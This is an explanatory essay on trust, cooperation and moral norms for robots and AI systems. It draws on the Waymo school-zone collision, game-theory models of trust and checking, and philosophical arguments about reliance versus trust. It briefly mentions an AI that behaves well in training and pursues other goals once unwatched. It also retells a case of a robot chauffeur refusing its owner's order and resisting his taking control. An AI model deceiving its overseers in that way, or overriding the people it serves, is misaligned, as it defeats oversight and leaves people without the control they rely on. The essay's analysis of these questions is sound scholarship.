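# Trust, Morality and Real-Time Ethical Decisions in Robots and AI Systems

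## What trust, cooperation and morality mean here

Robotics, psychology, economics and moral philosophy all study trust in machines. One question is what people have to believe about a robot, or about an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has no body, before they let it drive them, look after their parents or decide whether they get a loan. Another is what engineers would have to build to justify that belief. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that society will accept intelligent robots only if they follow its moral norms, and that doing so sometimes requires decisions with hardly any time to think. Others deny that "trust" is the right word for what people give a machine, or that moral conduct is what earns it.

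### A collision outside a school

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car, a Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo, was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was going 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Five vehicles were lined up in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

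Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and says that, in the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed. Waymo's comparison takes the car's position and speed as given and covers only how well the car and the human driver would have braked from there. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" before that point, so close to a school at drop-off time, with a crossing guard, other children and double-parked cars nearby.

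People on a street like that count on one another. A parent who lets a child out near a school trusts drivers to go slowly and watch for children. Drivers trust most people to stay on the curb until the road is clear. A driver who allowed for a child behind every parked car could never go faster than walking pace. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Kuipers argues in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) that trust lets people act as though only a few futures were possible, when considering every outcome would leave them unable to act. Engineers who program a driverless car must likewise decide how far its plans may depend on what the people outside usually do.

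Most of these expectations are social norms, which are shared expectations about conduct. Some norms are moral (do not endanger children), some are legal (stop at a red light) and some are conventions that a society could have settled differently, such as driving on the right. Norms let people count on strangers. People on that street didn't need to know who was driving the next car, which in this case was driverless.

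### Trust and the grounds for it

Kuipers adopts a definition of trust from research on business organizations. In *Not So Different After All* (1998), Rousseau and colleagues looked for common ground among disciplines that use the word differently. They defined trust as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability," which rests on "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another." The person who trusts has something to lose but goes ahead because she expects the other party to mean well or behave well.

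Rousseau and colleagues were building on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from taking a risk, since a person can be willing to take a risk and never have occasion to. They also distinguished it from being able to predict someone. In their example, a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, so employees can predict his reaction and, for that reason, avoid making themselves vulnerable to him. This distinction matters for machines because engineers often offer predictability as the reason people should trust a system.

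Trust sits in the person who trusts. Trustworthiness sits in the party she trusts, and it consists of whatever makes the trust well placed. Mayer and colleagues reviewed the many lists of such qualities that earlier writers had drawn up and reduced them to three:

- Ability is the skill and competence to do the thing in question. It holds for a particular domain: a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
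- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Mayer and colleagues give the case of a mentor who helps a junior colleague without any duty or reward.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not suffice, since someone may pursue profit at all costs with great consistency.

A person can have some of these qualities without the others. A mentor who has integrity but doesn't know the firm is of little help, and a kind mentor who doesn't know what to say to whom can wreck a mentee's career. Mayer and colleagues also expected the relative importance of the qualities to change over time. Early on, people can learn about a stranger's integrity from third parties, but evidence of the stranger's benevolence toward them builds up only as they deal with each other.

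Their model applies only to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition," or by choice, which is awkward when that party is a robot. Because the condition depends on perception, a robot could meet it for its user even if a philosopher would not see the robot as acting by choice.

### Reliance, performance trust and moral trust

English speakers also use "trust" for objects and institutions. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers notes that people trust the strength of a rope, the accuracy of a sensor, the company that made either, the bank that holds their savings and the agency that approves their medicines. A climber who puts her weight on a rope is vulnerable, but she has no expectations about the rope's intentions, because it has none. This attitude is usually called reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will work without assuming anything about its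 intentions.

Machines that choose among courses of action fall somewhere between a rope, which we rely on, and a stranger at the wheel, whom we trust. Researchers have therefore divided trust in machines into performance trust, which is trust that a machine is competent and reliable, and moral trust, which is trust that it will act honestly, fairly and with regard for others. Performance trust corresponds roughly to ability in the scheme of Mayer and colleagues, and moral trust to benevolence and integrity. Performance trust is also close to reliance, and some would say it is only reliance.

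One failure can damage trust in both a machine's competence and its moral character. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars over a defect that could make them slow or stop for school buses with flashing red lights and then pass them. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. An engineer would see a software fault and ask whether the update fixes it. A parent at the bus stop may well judge the car as she would a human driver who did the same, as someone who does not care enough about children to wait.

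Haring (2023), in *On Robot Acceptance and Trust*, complains that researchers and companies share no definition of trust and that several studies have redefined it to suit their own results, which makes experiments hard to compare. She also asks whether trust in robots is one thing or several, and cites Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, who reported evidence that it has separable components. Any finding that "trust" in a machine rose or fell therefore needs careful interpretation, because a questionnaire about whether a robot is dependable and one about whether it is sincere may produce different results for the same robot.

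### Cooperation, and two games that test it

Kuipers defines cooperation as two or more agents acting together for a common purpose or benefit. An agent is anything, human or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, forms some internal picture of them and acts to pursue goals. Each agent has its own goals, so agents may have to resolve conflicts between what is good for one and what is good for all. The computers that pass messages along the internet do not cooperate in this sense, because they have too little freedom to decide anything.

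The standard model of such conflicts is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This result is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

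The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners, which Kuipers retells in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* If both keep silent, each serves one year in jail; if both testify, each serves three; if only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four. Here too, a player who wants the good outcome has to risk the worst one and expect that her partner will not take advantage.

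The public goods game, a many-person version, shows how the problem grows with the group. Four people have $10 each, and an organizer doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone pays in, the pot of $40 becomes $80 and each leaves with $20. If one person holds back, the pot of $30 becomes $60, each gets $15, and the one who held back has $25 in all. Everyone has the same temptation, and if all four hold back, each leaves with only the original $10.

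In the trust game, the players move in turn. The first player receives a sum, say $10, and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter multiplies what she sends, often by three, and the second player decides how much to return. If she sends all $10 and it is tripled, the second player has $30. He can return $15, which leaves her $5 better off than if she had sent nothing, or keep it all, which leaves her with nothing. A second player who cares only about money keeps it all. A first player who expects this sends nothing, so the money is never multiplied. Experimenters use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma a single choice reflects both.

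These readings need some caution, because people may send money out of generosity or because they enjoy a gamble. Mayer and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation does not require trust, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

Kuipers replies that a credible threat removes the risk of exploitation, which makes such cases coerced cooperation, and that voluntary cooperation still needs trust. A second objection comes from Cook, Hardin and Levi, who in *Cooperation Without Trust?* use the word "trust" only for relationships in which one party takes the other's interests to heart as its own. Under that strict definition, much cooperation does happen without trust. Under the broader definition of Rousseau and colleagues, little does, because they count willingly accepting vulnerability in the expectation of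 good conduct as trust. The dispute is therefore largely about what the word means, and "cooperation requires trust" is a weaker claim than it sounds. No definition settles whether a machine can be one of the parties.

### Three theories of right conduct

Kuipers describes ethics as a body of knowledge about how a person should act in particular situations and what sort of person to be. Members of a society mostly share this knowledge, though it varies between places and periods. He uses "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably, though some scholars reserve "morality" for personal beliefs and "ethics" for what a society teaches. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes conduct right, and three of them recur in work on robots.

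Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that people must do some things, such as keep promises, and must not do others, such as kill. Immanuel Kant's test for a duty was whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. Such rules are clear and easy to explain, but they have exceptions, and someone has to say where the rules come from.

According to utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most good, counting everyone's good, not only the agent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a utilitarian would add the two rewards in each cell and cooperate whatever the partner did. Cooperating yields a total of 6 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the partner defects. A utilitarian may also have to do things that most people find repellent, if doing them produces more total good.

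Virtue ethics starts from character. Aristotle compared virtues such as courage and honesty to a craft like carpentry, which people practice until it becomes second nature. A person who wants to act well looks to examples of good and bad conduct and tries to follow the good ones. This approach gives less definite guidance than a rule but works better in situations that no rule covers.

### Moral decisions and deadlines

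A robot makes its own decisions in a limited sense. According to Kuipers, people give the robot goals and planning methods, and it works out subgoals and actions from its own model of the situation. Such a decision counts as a moral decision when it affects the interests of others and norms apply to it, so that people can sensibly call it right or wrong. Choosing to pass a line of cars outside a school at 17 mph is a moral decision because it involves weighing some people's time against the safety of others, while choosing the background color of a car's display is not. A robot can make moral decisions in this sense without having a conscience or bearing blame. Kuipers says that robots can follow social norms without being true moral agents who take responsibility for what they do.

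Some of these decisions must be made in real time, which means they become useless or harmful if they come after a limit the situation sets. In Santa Monica the limit depended on where the girl was and how fast the car was going, and at 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet every second. Even a perfect decision about whether to brake would have been useless once the car had passed the spot. A bank's program that decides on a mortgage also makes a moral decision, since it can treat applicants fairly or unfairly, but an extra hour of computing would do little harm.

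Each decision in a drive has its own deadline. The car had to brake almost at once, but there was more time for the earlier choices of speed for that block and of the street on which to leave the school. Much of what people would call careful driving happens in decisions like these, well before an emergency. The federal regulator's question about caution concerns such decisions.

### Three views of what people need from a machine

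In the norm view, which is Kuipers's, a robot that acts among people is a participant in society and has to earn trust as people do, by following moral and other norms. In the reliance view, a machine has no intentions toward anyone, so people can rely on it but can trust or distrust only the people and companies behind it. The calibration view sets that dispute aside and concerns whether a person's trust matches what the machine can actually do, since too much trust is dangerous and too little is wasteful. Applied to the car in Santa Monica, the norm view raises the question of whether the car drove as a considerate member of the community would, the reliance view that of what Waymo owed the girl and her parents, and the calibration view that of whether people on that street expected more of the car than it could deliver. People who hold these views can agree on a good deal in practice,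 including that the car should have good brakes and sensors. They disagree about whether a machine can be a proper object of trust at all, and about whether its moral conduct, as distinct from its competence, changes how people treat it. The first disagreement is mostly philosophical, but experiments and the record of machines in use can provide evidence on the second.

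## The view that robots must follow moral norms to be trusted

Kuipers's argument for the norm view is mostly about people, and he discusses robots only near the end. He starts with what trust does for a society.

### From norms to resources

A society depends on what its members produce, and they produce more together than apart. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers borrows an example from the writer Robert Wright. Hunters who kill a whale have more meat than they can eat before it spoils. Their hungry neighbors value the surplus far more than they do, so both groups gain if the hunters share it in return for help when they need it later. Division of labor, shared equipment and markets bring similar gains.

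Once the hunters give the meat away, however, they have only a promise. The neighbors may break it, just as partners in any joint effort may contribute less or take more than their share. If the hunters expected this, they would let the meat rot. They give it away only if they trust the neighbors enough to take that risk.

Morality helps make that trust reasonable. A society teaches its members norms such as keeping promises and leaving other people's property alone. These norms show people how to be trustworthy and what to look for when judging whether others are. If enough members follow them, trust is usually well placed, people can cooperate and the society has more resources. Kuipers argues that, over generations, a society that manages this well copes better with threats, which helps its norms survive.

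Kuipers argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that a society needs cooperation, cooperation needs trust, and morality is one way to get that trust. He writes that his argument "inverts this usual dependency", since most people would start with morality and treat trust as what others come to feel toward someone who behaves well. The order matters to engineers because anyone who starts with morality has to know what is right to build a moral robot, and philosophers have debated that for centuries without agreeing. An engineer who starts with cooperation can ask what people need to be able to count on, and can learn a good deal about that by watching them.

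His simplest example is driving on one side of the road. Before the early twentieth century, people could drive anywhere on it. If they still did, everyone would have to go slowly and carefully, and there would be jams and accidents anyway. When nearly everyone keeps to the right, they all travel faster and more safely, without having to negotiate with oncoming drivers. The norms against killing and stealing work similarly. People who can count on most others not to attack or rob them spend less on protection and repair, and society can use the savings for something else.

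The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a little too easy an example, though. A driver who keeps left when everyone else keeps right gains nothing and will probably crash, so self-interest is enough to maintain the norm. Stop signs are a harder case, because a driver who runs one may save half a minute by putting other people at risk. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves the same temptation to gain at someone else's expense. Kuipers does mention norms for intersections, and his argument depends on norms like those much more than on the choice between left and right.

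He draws on the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry to link morality to cooperation. Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative conduct, including helping relatives, returning favors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. They almost always found such conduct mentioned, and always as something good. That is decent evidence that people everywhere value cooperation, but it can't show that they came to value it because it brought in resources.

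Curry and his colleagues claimed that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the view that morality is only this the "Cooperation Dogma," and critics cite moral rules about sex, dead bodies and the treatment of cattle in India as counterexamples. Kuipers makes the weaker claim that supporting trust and cooperation is one function of ethics among others. He also thinks that some apparent exceptions do support cooperation. Caring for disabled members uses up a community's resources, but people are more willing to join a dangerous hunt when they know their community will look after them if they are hurt.

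If robots drive cars or look after children or old people, they too take part in society, and people will have to be able to count on them. Kuipers says a robot that cannot meet the responsibilities of a member of society will lose the opportunity to be one. He concedes that for now only the robot's designer, manufacturer or owner cares about that loss, but he thinks this is reason enough to hold robots to the standard. The pressure to behave well therefore acts on companies, even though people watch the robot's behavior.

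### Agents that pursue their own reward

An engineer might hope to get robots to cooperate by designing them as standard rational agents. According to the leading textbook in AI, such an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers one state of the world to another. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

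Maximizing utility doesn't require selfishness. A designer could write a utility function that gives weight to equality or to everyone's welfare. But such functions are hard to build, and Kuipers observes that in practice utility usually represents the agent's own reward, a practice he objects to. An agent of this kind treats a partner's vulnerability as an opportunity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two such agents end up with 1 each, and neither gets the extra reward that tempted them to defect.

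The damage also extends beyond the game, because victims stop trusting whoever exploited them, and a bad reputation leads to fewer offers of cooperation later. Kuipers worries most about many decision makers, including companies and governments, using models that leave out trust, because each of them uses up a little of the trust they all depend on.

When a calculation recommends an outcome that is obviously worse for everyone than another available one, he takes that as a sign that the model has left something out. "It is the model that is wrong, not the math," he told the magazine of Swarthmore College. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he thinks the missing element is trustworthiness.

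### Adding trustworthiness to the reward

He fixes this by including it. Suppose A gets a reward r for cooperating and a penalty q for defecting, on top of the original rewards. A's totals are then as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + r | r |
| **A defects** | 5 − q | 1 − q |

If the partner cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 + r is more than 5 − q, that is, when r + q is more than 2. If the partner defects, A does better by cooperating when r is more than 1 − q, that is, when r + q is more than 1. There are therefore three cases, depending on whether r + q is below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2.

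| r + q | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

If the value is below 1, the dilemma is unchanged. If it is above 2, the dilemma disappears because cooperating is best whatever B does, and two such agents each get 3, which they could not reach before.

When r + q is between 1 and 2, A's best reply is to defect if B cooperates and to cooperate if B defects. Suppose r + q = 1.5 and B will cooperate with probability p. A's expected total is 3p + r from cooperating and 1 + 4p − q from defecting, so A should cooperate only if p is below 0.5. The more A trusts B to cooperate, the more reason A has to take advantage of B. A designer who added a moral term to the reward but made it too small would therefore get a machine that behaves worse toward people it expects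 to cooperate.

Kuipers's own example uses the jail sentences, with a reward of 1 for keeping silent and a penalty of 1 for testifying. The repair succeeds there because testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the partner does, so r + q only has to exceed 1, and his is 2. With the rewards in the table, r + q must exceed 2, so the same numbers just fall short. If B cooperates, A gets 4 either way and has no reason to prefer cooperation. If all the original rewards were multiplied by ten, r + q would have to exceed 20, so a fixed bonus for good behavior stops working once the stakes are high enough.

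One objection is that the new table no longer describes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers agrees and says that this is the point, because the old table poorly described two people who care whether they can be trusted. Some critics would count only "objective" quantities such as money or jail time. He replies that a poker player who considers only the expected value of the cards, and never how likely the opponent is to bluff, will play badly.

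But the poker player's judgment of an opponent changes her estimate of what the opponent will do, not what a pot is worth to her. The repair changes only what outcomes are worth to A. When r + q is above 2, A cooperates with everybody, including a partner who has defected every time so far. Over ten rounds against such a partner, A gets nothing from the original rewards and the partner gets 50, whereas each would have got 10 if A had defected too. Kuipers says that norms help people both to be trustworthy and to recognize who is. The repair makes A trustworthy but doesn't help it recognize whom to trust.

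Trust matters again if the reward and penalty apply only when the partner cooperates. A then gains by honoring B's trust and loses by betraying it, but has no obligation to a defector. If r + q is above 2, A's best reply is to do whatever B does. When A doesn't know what B will do, it should cooperate if the probability p that B will cooperate is greater than 1/(r + q − 1). If r + q = 3, p must be above 1/2. A's decision therefore depends on its estimate of p, which it can get only by finding out how B behaves.

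### When to stop checking a partner

A customer can read every line of a bill or compare a chatbot's recommendation with other products, but doing so every time would take too much effort. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a way of saving this effort, because a person who trusts a partner checks less often. This differs slightly from the definition by Rousseau and colleagues, since somebody may stop checking out of laziness. Its advantage is that an observer can count checks without knowing what goes on inside either party.

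Their model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both players 1, mutual defection gives both 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. A pair plays 50 rounds on average. Finding out what the partner really did costs 0.25 each time. The population of 100 contains up to five kinds of player:

- Some always cooperate and some always defect, and neither kind checks anything.
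- Tit-for-tat players cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move, so they have to check every round.
- Trust-based cooperators start with tit-for-tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, they simply cooperate and check one round in four, on average. If they catch a defection they go back to tit-for-tat.
- Trust-based defectors cooperate until they have earned that trust, then defect for good.

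Players tend to imitate others who are doing better, and occasionally one tries something new. Han and colleagues call a strategy successful if, over a long time, the whole population uses it more often than any other.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 on checks, while two trust-based cooperators each spend about 3.7. When checking has no cost, the two strategies do about equally well. As the cost rises, tit-for-tat quickly disappears, and trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3 per check. When the cost is very high, players who always defect take over, but players still cooperate somewhat more than in a population without the trust-based strategies.

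The trust-based defector is the obvious danger. A cooperator who checks one round in four suffers about four bad rounds before noticing, while one who checks only one round in 25 would suffer about 21 bad rounds out of the 47 that remain after the first three. An intermediate amount of trust is therefore best, unless checking doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Han and colleagues find that when checking reduces payoffs only slightly and trusting players rarely check, trust lowers cooperation because it helps these defectors, whereas tit-for-tat players would have kept them out.

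When pairs play only 20 rounds on average and the payoffs are enormous compared with the cost of a check, the trust-based defectors win easily, because a single betrayal gains more than the remaining rounds can make up for. In longer relationships, trust survives even at high stakes. The model puts trust at some disadvantage here because it assumes that exploiters know exactly when their partner will relax, whereas a real cheat would have to guess.

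Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extend the model to other games and allow for mistakes. In the Snowdrift game, each player prefers that the other do the work but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. Kuipers's repair produces this game when r + q is between 1 and 2. In the Stag Hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other will, as in the conditional version of the repair. Trust-based cooperators are common in all three games, but when nobody makes mistakes, they raise cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect is strong. In the Stag Hunt, tit-for-tat gets cooperation started, and then players who always cooperate take over because checking lowers a player's payoff and they never check.

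This changes when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and cooperation can collapse. A trusting player often doesn't retaliate, because she wasn't checking and missed the accident. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based strategies increase cooperation most when players get about 2 or 3 percent of their moves wrong. Trust also helps in the Stag Hunt once players make mistakes. Reducing checks from one round in four to one in 25 still lowers cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it raises cooperation in the two milder games.

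These are models of imitation, and Perret and colleagues list several things the models leave out. Players cannot adjust how much evidence they need before they trust, and they never forgive a defection they catch. Checking also takes every player the same effort, which is unlikely when one side is a machine that can read the other's records in a second. Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector with an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once people stop watching. A long record of good behavior is weak evidence that such a system can be trusted, because building that record is the first part of its strategy.

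The results are mixed for Kuipers. They support his claim that cooperation takes fewer resources when there is trust, and so becomes more common. They also supply the judgment about partners that his proposed repair lacks. But the players in these populations have no morals, and under the right conditions they cooperate by copying whichever strategies do best.

### Could self-interest do the same work?

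Game theorists have long known that selfish players can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose also that one player's partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never afterwards. If w is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout brings 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when w is one half or more. A pair who expect at least two rounds on average can therefore cooperate without caring about each other or about right and wrong.

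Kuipers thinks this result is fragile. It fails if both players know which round is the last, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. It also assumes that the partners play the same game repeatedly, whereas people who deal with each other face a different situation nearly every time. Many of the interactions he cares about are also between strangers. A driver and a child crossing the street will probably never meet again. Han and colleagues note that people in the trust game usually send money to anonymous strangers whom they will meet only once. This gives Kuipers some support, because fear of losing a future partner can't explain why they send it.

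The reply is less convincing for machines. A pedestrian may meet a particular robotaxi only once, but the company's cars meet the city's residents thousands of times a day. Kuipers himself says that when self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, one car's behavior is evidence about all the others. The single encounters therefore add up to a repeated game between the company and the public, which gives the company a commercial reason to make its cars behave well, at least where people can see them.

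*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song et al., 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt AI systems and whether to check them, and developers who decide whether to pay for safety. For example, if a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 1, and regulators impose a penalty of 0.5 for an unsafe product, then a safe developer makes 3 per round and an unsafe one makes 3.5 when users never check. If users check every round and leave after the first bad one, the unsafe developer makes its 3.5 only once. Checking therefore gives developers a reason to make safe products. But when all developers do so, users who don't check do slightly better than users who do. Other users copy them, and unsafe products become more profitable again.

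The populations in this model settle into one of three states: developers sell unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, or safe systems that are widely used. The third state appears only when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks are still practical for users, so it requires both rules and trust. This result depends on the payoffs that Bashir and colleagues chose to include, and the developers in their model have no conscience or professional pride that might keep them honest when unchecked. Kuipers cites legal scholars who believe that people are trustworthy mostly because they accept social norms, and only secondarily because they fear the law.

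I would not base the norm view on that last point, because a car cannot itself accept anything. A better reply is that people need norms to judge a car's behavior. In a game, the experimenter labels one move "cooperate" and the other "defect," but nobody labels the moves on a street. When a car passes a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at 17 mph, people can reward or punish the company only if they have some idea of whether that was acceptable, and they get that idea from norms about children, schools and speed. Self-interest may be enough to make a company want its cars to behave well, but the company cannot work out from self-interest alone what behaving well is. So the objection weakens Kuipers's claim that agents maximizing their own reward will destroy trust, but not his claim that robots have to follow social norms, since he never required that they follow them for moral reasons.

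### Norms that are cohesive and unjust

This reply makes norms the standard of good conduct, but some norms are terrible. Members of a society can trust and cooperate with one another while enslaving or excluding other people. Kuipers notes that customs of dress, speech and table manners have little to do with safety but show who belongs. People presume that those who belong are trustworthy and that outsiders are less so. This makes cooperation easier within the group but, as he acknowledges, also encourages discrimination and racism.

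This is a practical difficulty for robots. A guard robot that stopped only people who looked like outsiders might be following a local norm accurately, and the locals might trust it more for doing so. A machine can also acquire such a norm without anyone programming it on purpose. Kuipers describes an insurer's computer model that used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because minority patients had received less treatment for the same illness, the model rated them as less ill than they were. Kuipers presents this as a case of a model that left out something important, but the model also picked up an injustice from the records of a society that had practiced it.

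Kuipers offers a partial answer, which is that norms change. He describes how people explain and defend their actions to one another, and some come to see a practice differently. Once enough of them do, a society's opinion can shift surprisingly fast. Harmful practices can also die out because they place too great a burden on a society, and he gives the example of human sacrifice among the Aztecs and Incas. He adds that everyone belongs to several overlapping societies, such as a family, a profession and a nation, whose norms may conflict. A person can therefore use one set of norms to criticize another, and a robot's designers could in principle do the same.

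None of this fully makes his case. A practice that badly harms its victims may do little harm to anyone else, in which case nothing in his chain from norms to resources will gradually eliminate it. Exploitation can even bring in resources. He might say that a society which treats part of its population this way loses those people's cooperation and is poorer for it. That is often true, but it makes the wrong of slavery depend on an economic estimate, and few people would accept that as the reason it is wrong. In the 2018 article he says that robots' conduct will vary from one society to another, but he doesn't discuss the matter further.

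His account of why people trust those who follow their norms may well be right, but it doesn't establish which norms deserve to be followed. Engineers can't avoid that philosophical question by asking what people need to count on when two groups of people need to count on different things. A company putting a robot on a street has to decide whose trust it is trying to earn.

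## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

On the reliance view, only the company can earn that trust. A robot may work well or badly, and people may be wise or foolish to rely on it. But anyone who claims to trust it is making a category mistake, applying an idea to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what the number seven weighs.

### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

The argument starts from the distinction between reliance and trust that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She complained that the great moral philosophers had barely sketched a theory of trust. Plato presumably expected the rulers of his ideal republic to trust their subordinates not to poison the wine, but he did not dwell on trustworthiness as a virtue such a society needs.

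Suppose a man gets up each morning when he hears his neighbor's car start at seven. If the neighbor takes a day off, the man oversleeps, but he has no grounds for complaint, because the neighbor never agreed to wake him. He would have grounds if the neighbor had promised to ring his doorbell and didn't. The man would then have trusted his neighbor, rather than only relied on him.

Many philosophers after Baier turned this contrast into a test, in which trust exposes people to betrayal but reliance exposes them only to disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's own wording was looser. She wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Most of the later literature dropped "let down", which is a pity, because many people would say that a machine that failed them badly had let them down.

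The test also has two versions. *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* reports that opponents of trust in AI argue that people do not feel betrayed when automata fail. This is a psychological claim, and owners who did feel betrayed by their robots would be evidence against it. The other version holds that such a feeling would be out of place even if people had it. This version makes a stronger case against trusting machines because owners' anger is no evidence against it, since people also get angry at chairs they have walked into.

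### What a machine would need

*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), argues that machines can be relied on but not trusted. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group, which in 2019 had called for both AI technology and the organizations that make and use it to be trustworthy. He accepts that people can trust the organizations. To argue that they cannot trust the technology, he compares three accounts of what it means for one party, A, to trust another, B, to do something.

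| | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believes B is competent to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B can betray A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B's motive | Doesn't matter | Goodwill toward A | Commitment to what B ought to do for A |

AI can meet the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be harmed if it isn't. So AI can be trusted on the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from past performance. Ryan replies that prediction is only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his women employees well because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his conduct accurately, yet few people would say they trust him. People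 can also trust others despite a poor record, as when enemies who have broken earlier agreements sign a peace treaty.

The example of the employer shows that a hostile motive rules out trust, but Ryan still has to show that the lack of any motive does too. The women don't trust the employer because he has a bad motive and is waiting for a chance to act on it, whereas a machine without motives has none to act on.

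Ryan does so through the other two accounts. On the affective account, B must care about A and be moved by the thought that A is counting on her. A friend, for example, keeps a secret because he cares about the person who told him, not because he would get into trouble for repeating it. Designers can program a machine to display concern, but in Ryan's view a machine feels nothing, so it cannot care about anyone or be moved by their dependence on it.

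On the normative account, A can trust B only if B understands what A expects, is free to decide whether to do it, and is someone A can properly blame. That freedom includes breaking a confidence for good reason. A trustworthy person would call the police, for example, if a friend confided that he had a kidnapped politician in his basement. Ryan thinks AI does not meet these conditions because it cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

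Ryan illustrates this with Herman Tavani's story about a future car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani needs to get his wife to a hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no other choice. Ryan takes this as a clear case of misplaced trust. It is also a case of being let down, Baier's neglected middle term, which Ryan omits when he divides responses into betrayal and disappointment.

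Ryan also groups a dog that tears up the couch with a broken elevator and a computer that won't start. This is odd on the affective account, because many dogs plainly care about their owners. But a dog is not answerable, since it cannot explain itself or owe anyone compensation. If dogs belong with elevators, then the argument must depend mostly on answerability and much less on feeling.

Ryan accepts that people can trust a company such as eBay, and he mentions a dispute among philosophers about what that means. Some say that the company itself has commitments to its customers, and others that customers really trust the people who work there. If the first group is right, then something without feelings can properly be trusted, provided it can be held to its commitments. A court can hold a company to its commitments by fining it, but nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to fine a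 car.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for particular tasks, and regarded anything more general as speculative. The chatbots that people now consult about almost everything do not fit easily within that limit. But handling a wider range of tasks does not by itself give a system goodwill or anything to lose, so the argument applies to chatbots much as it did to the systems of 2020.

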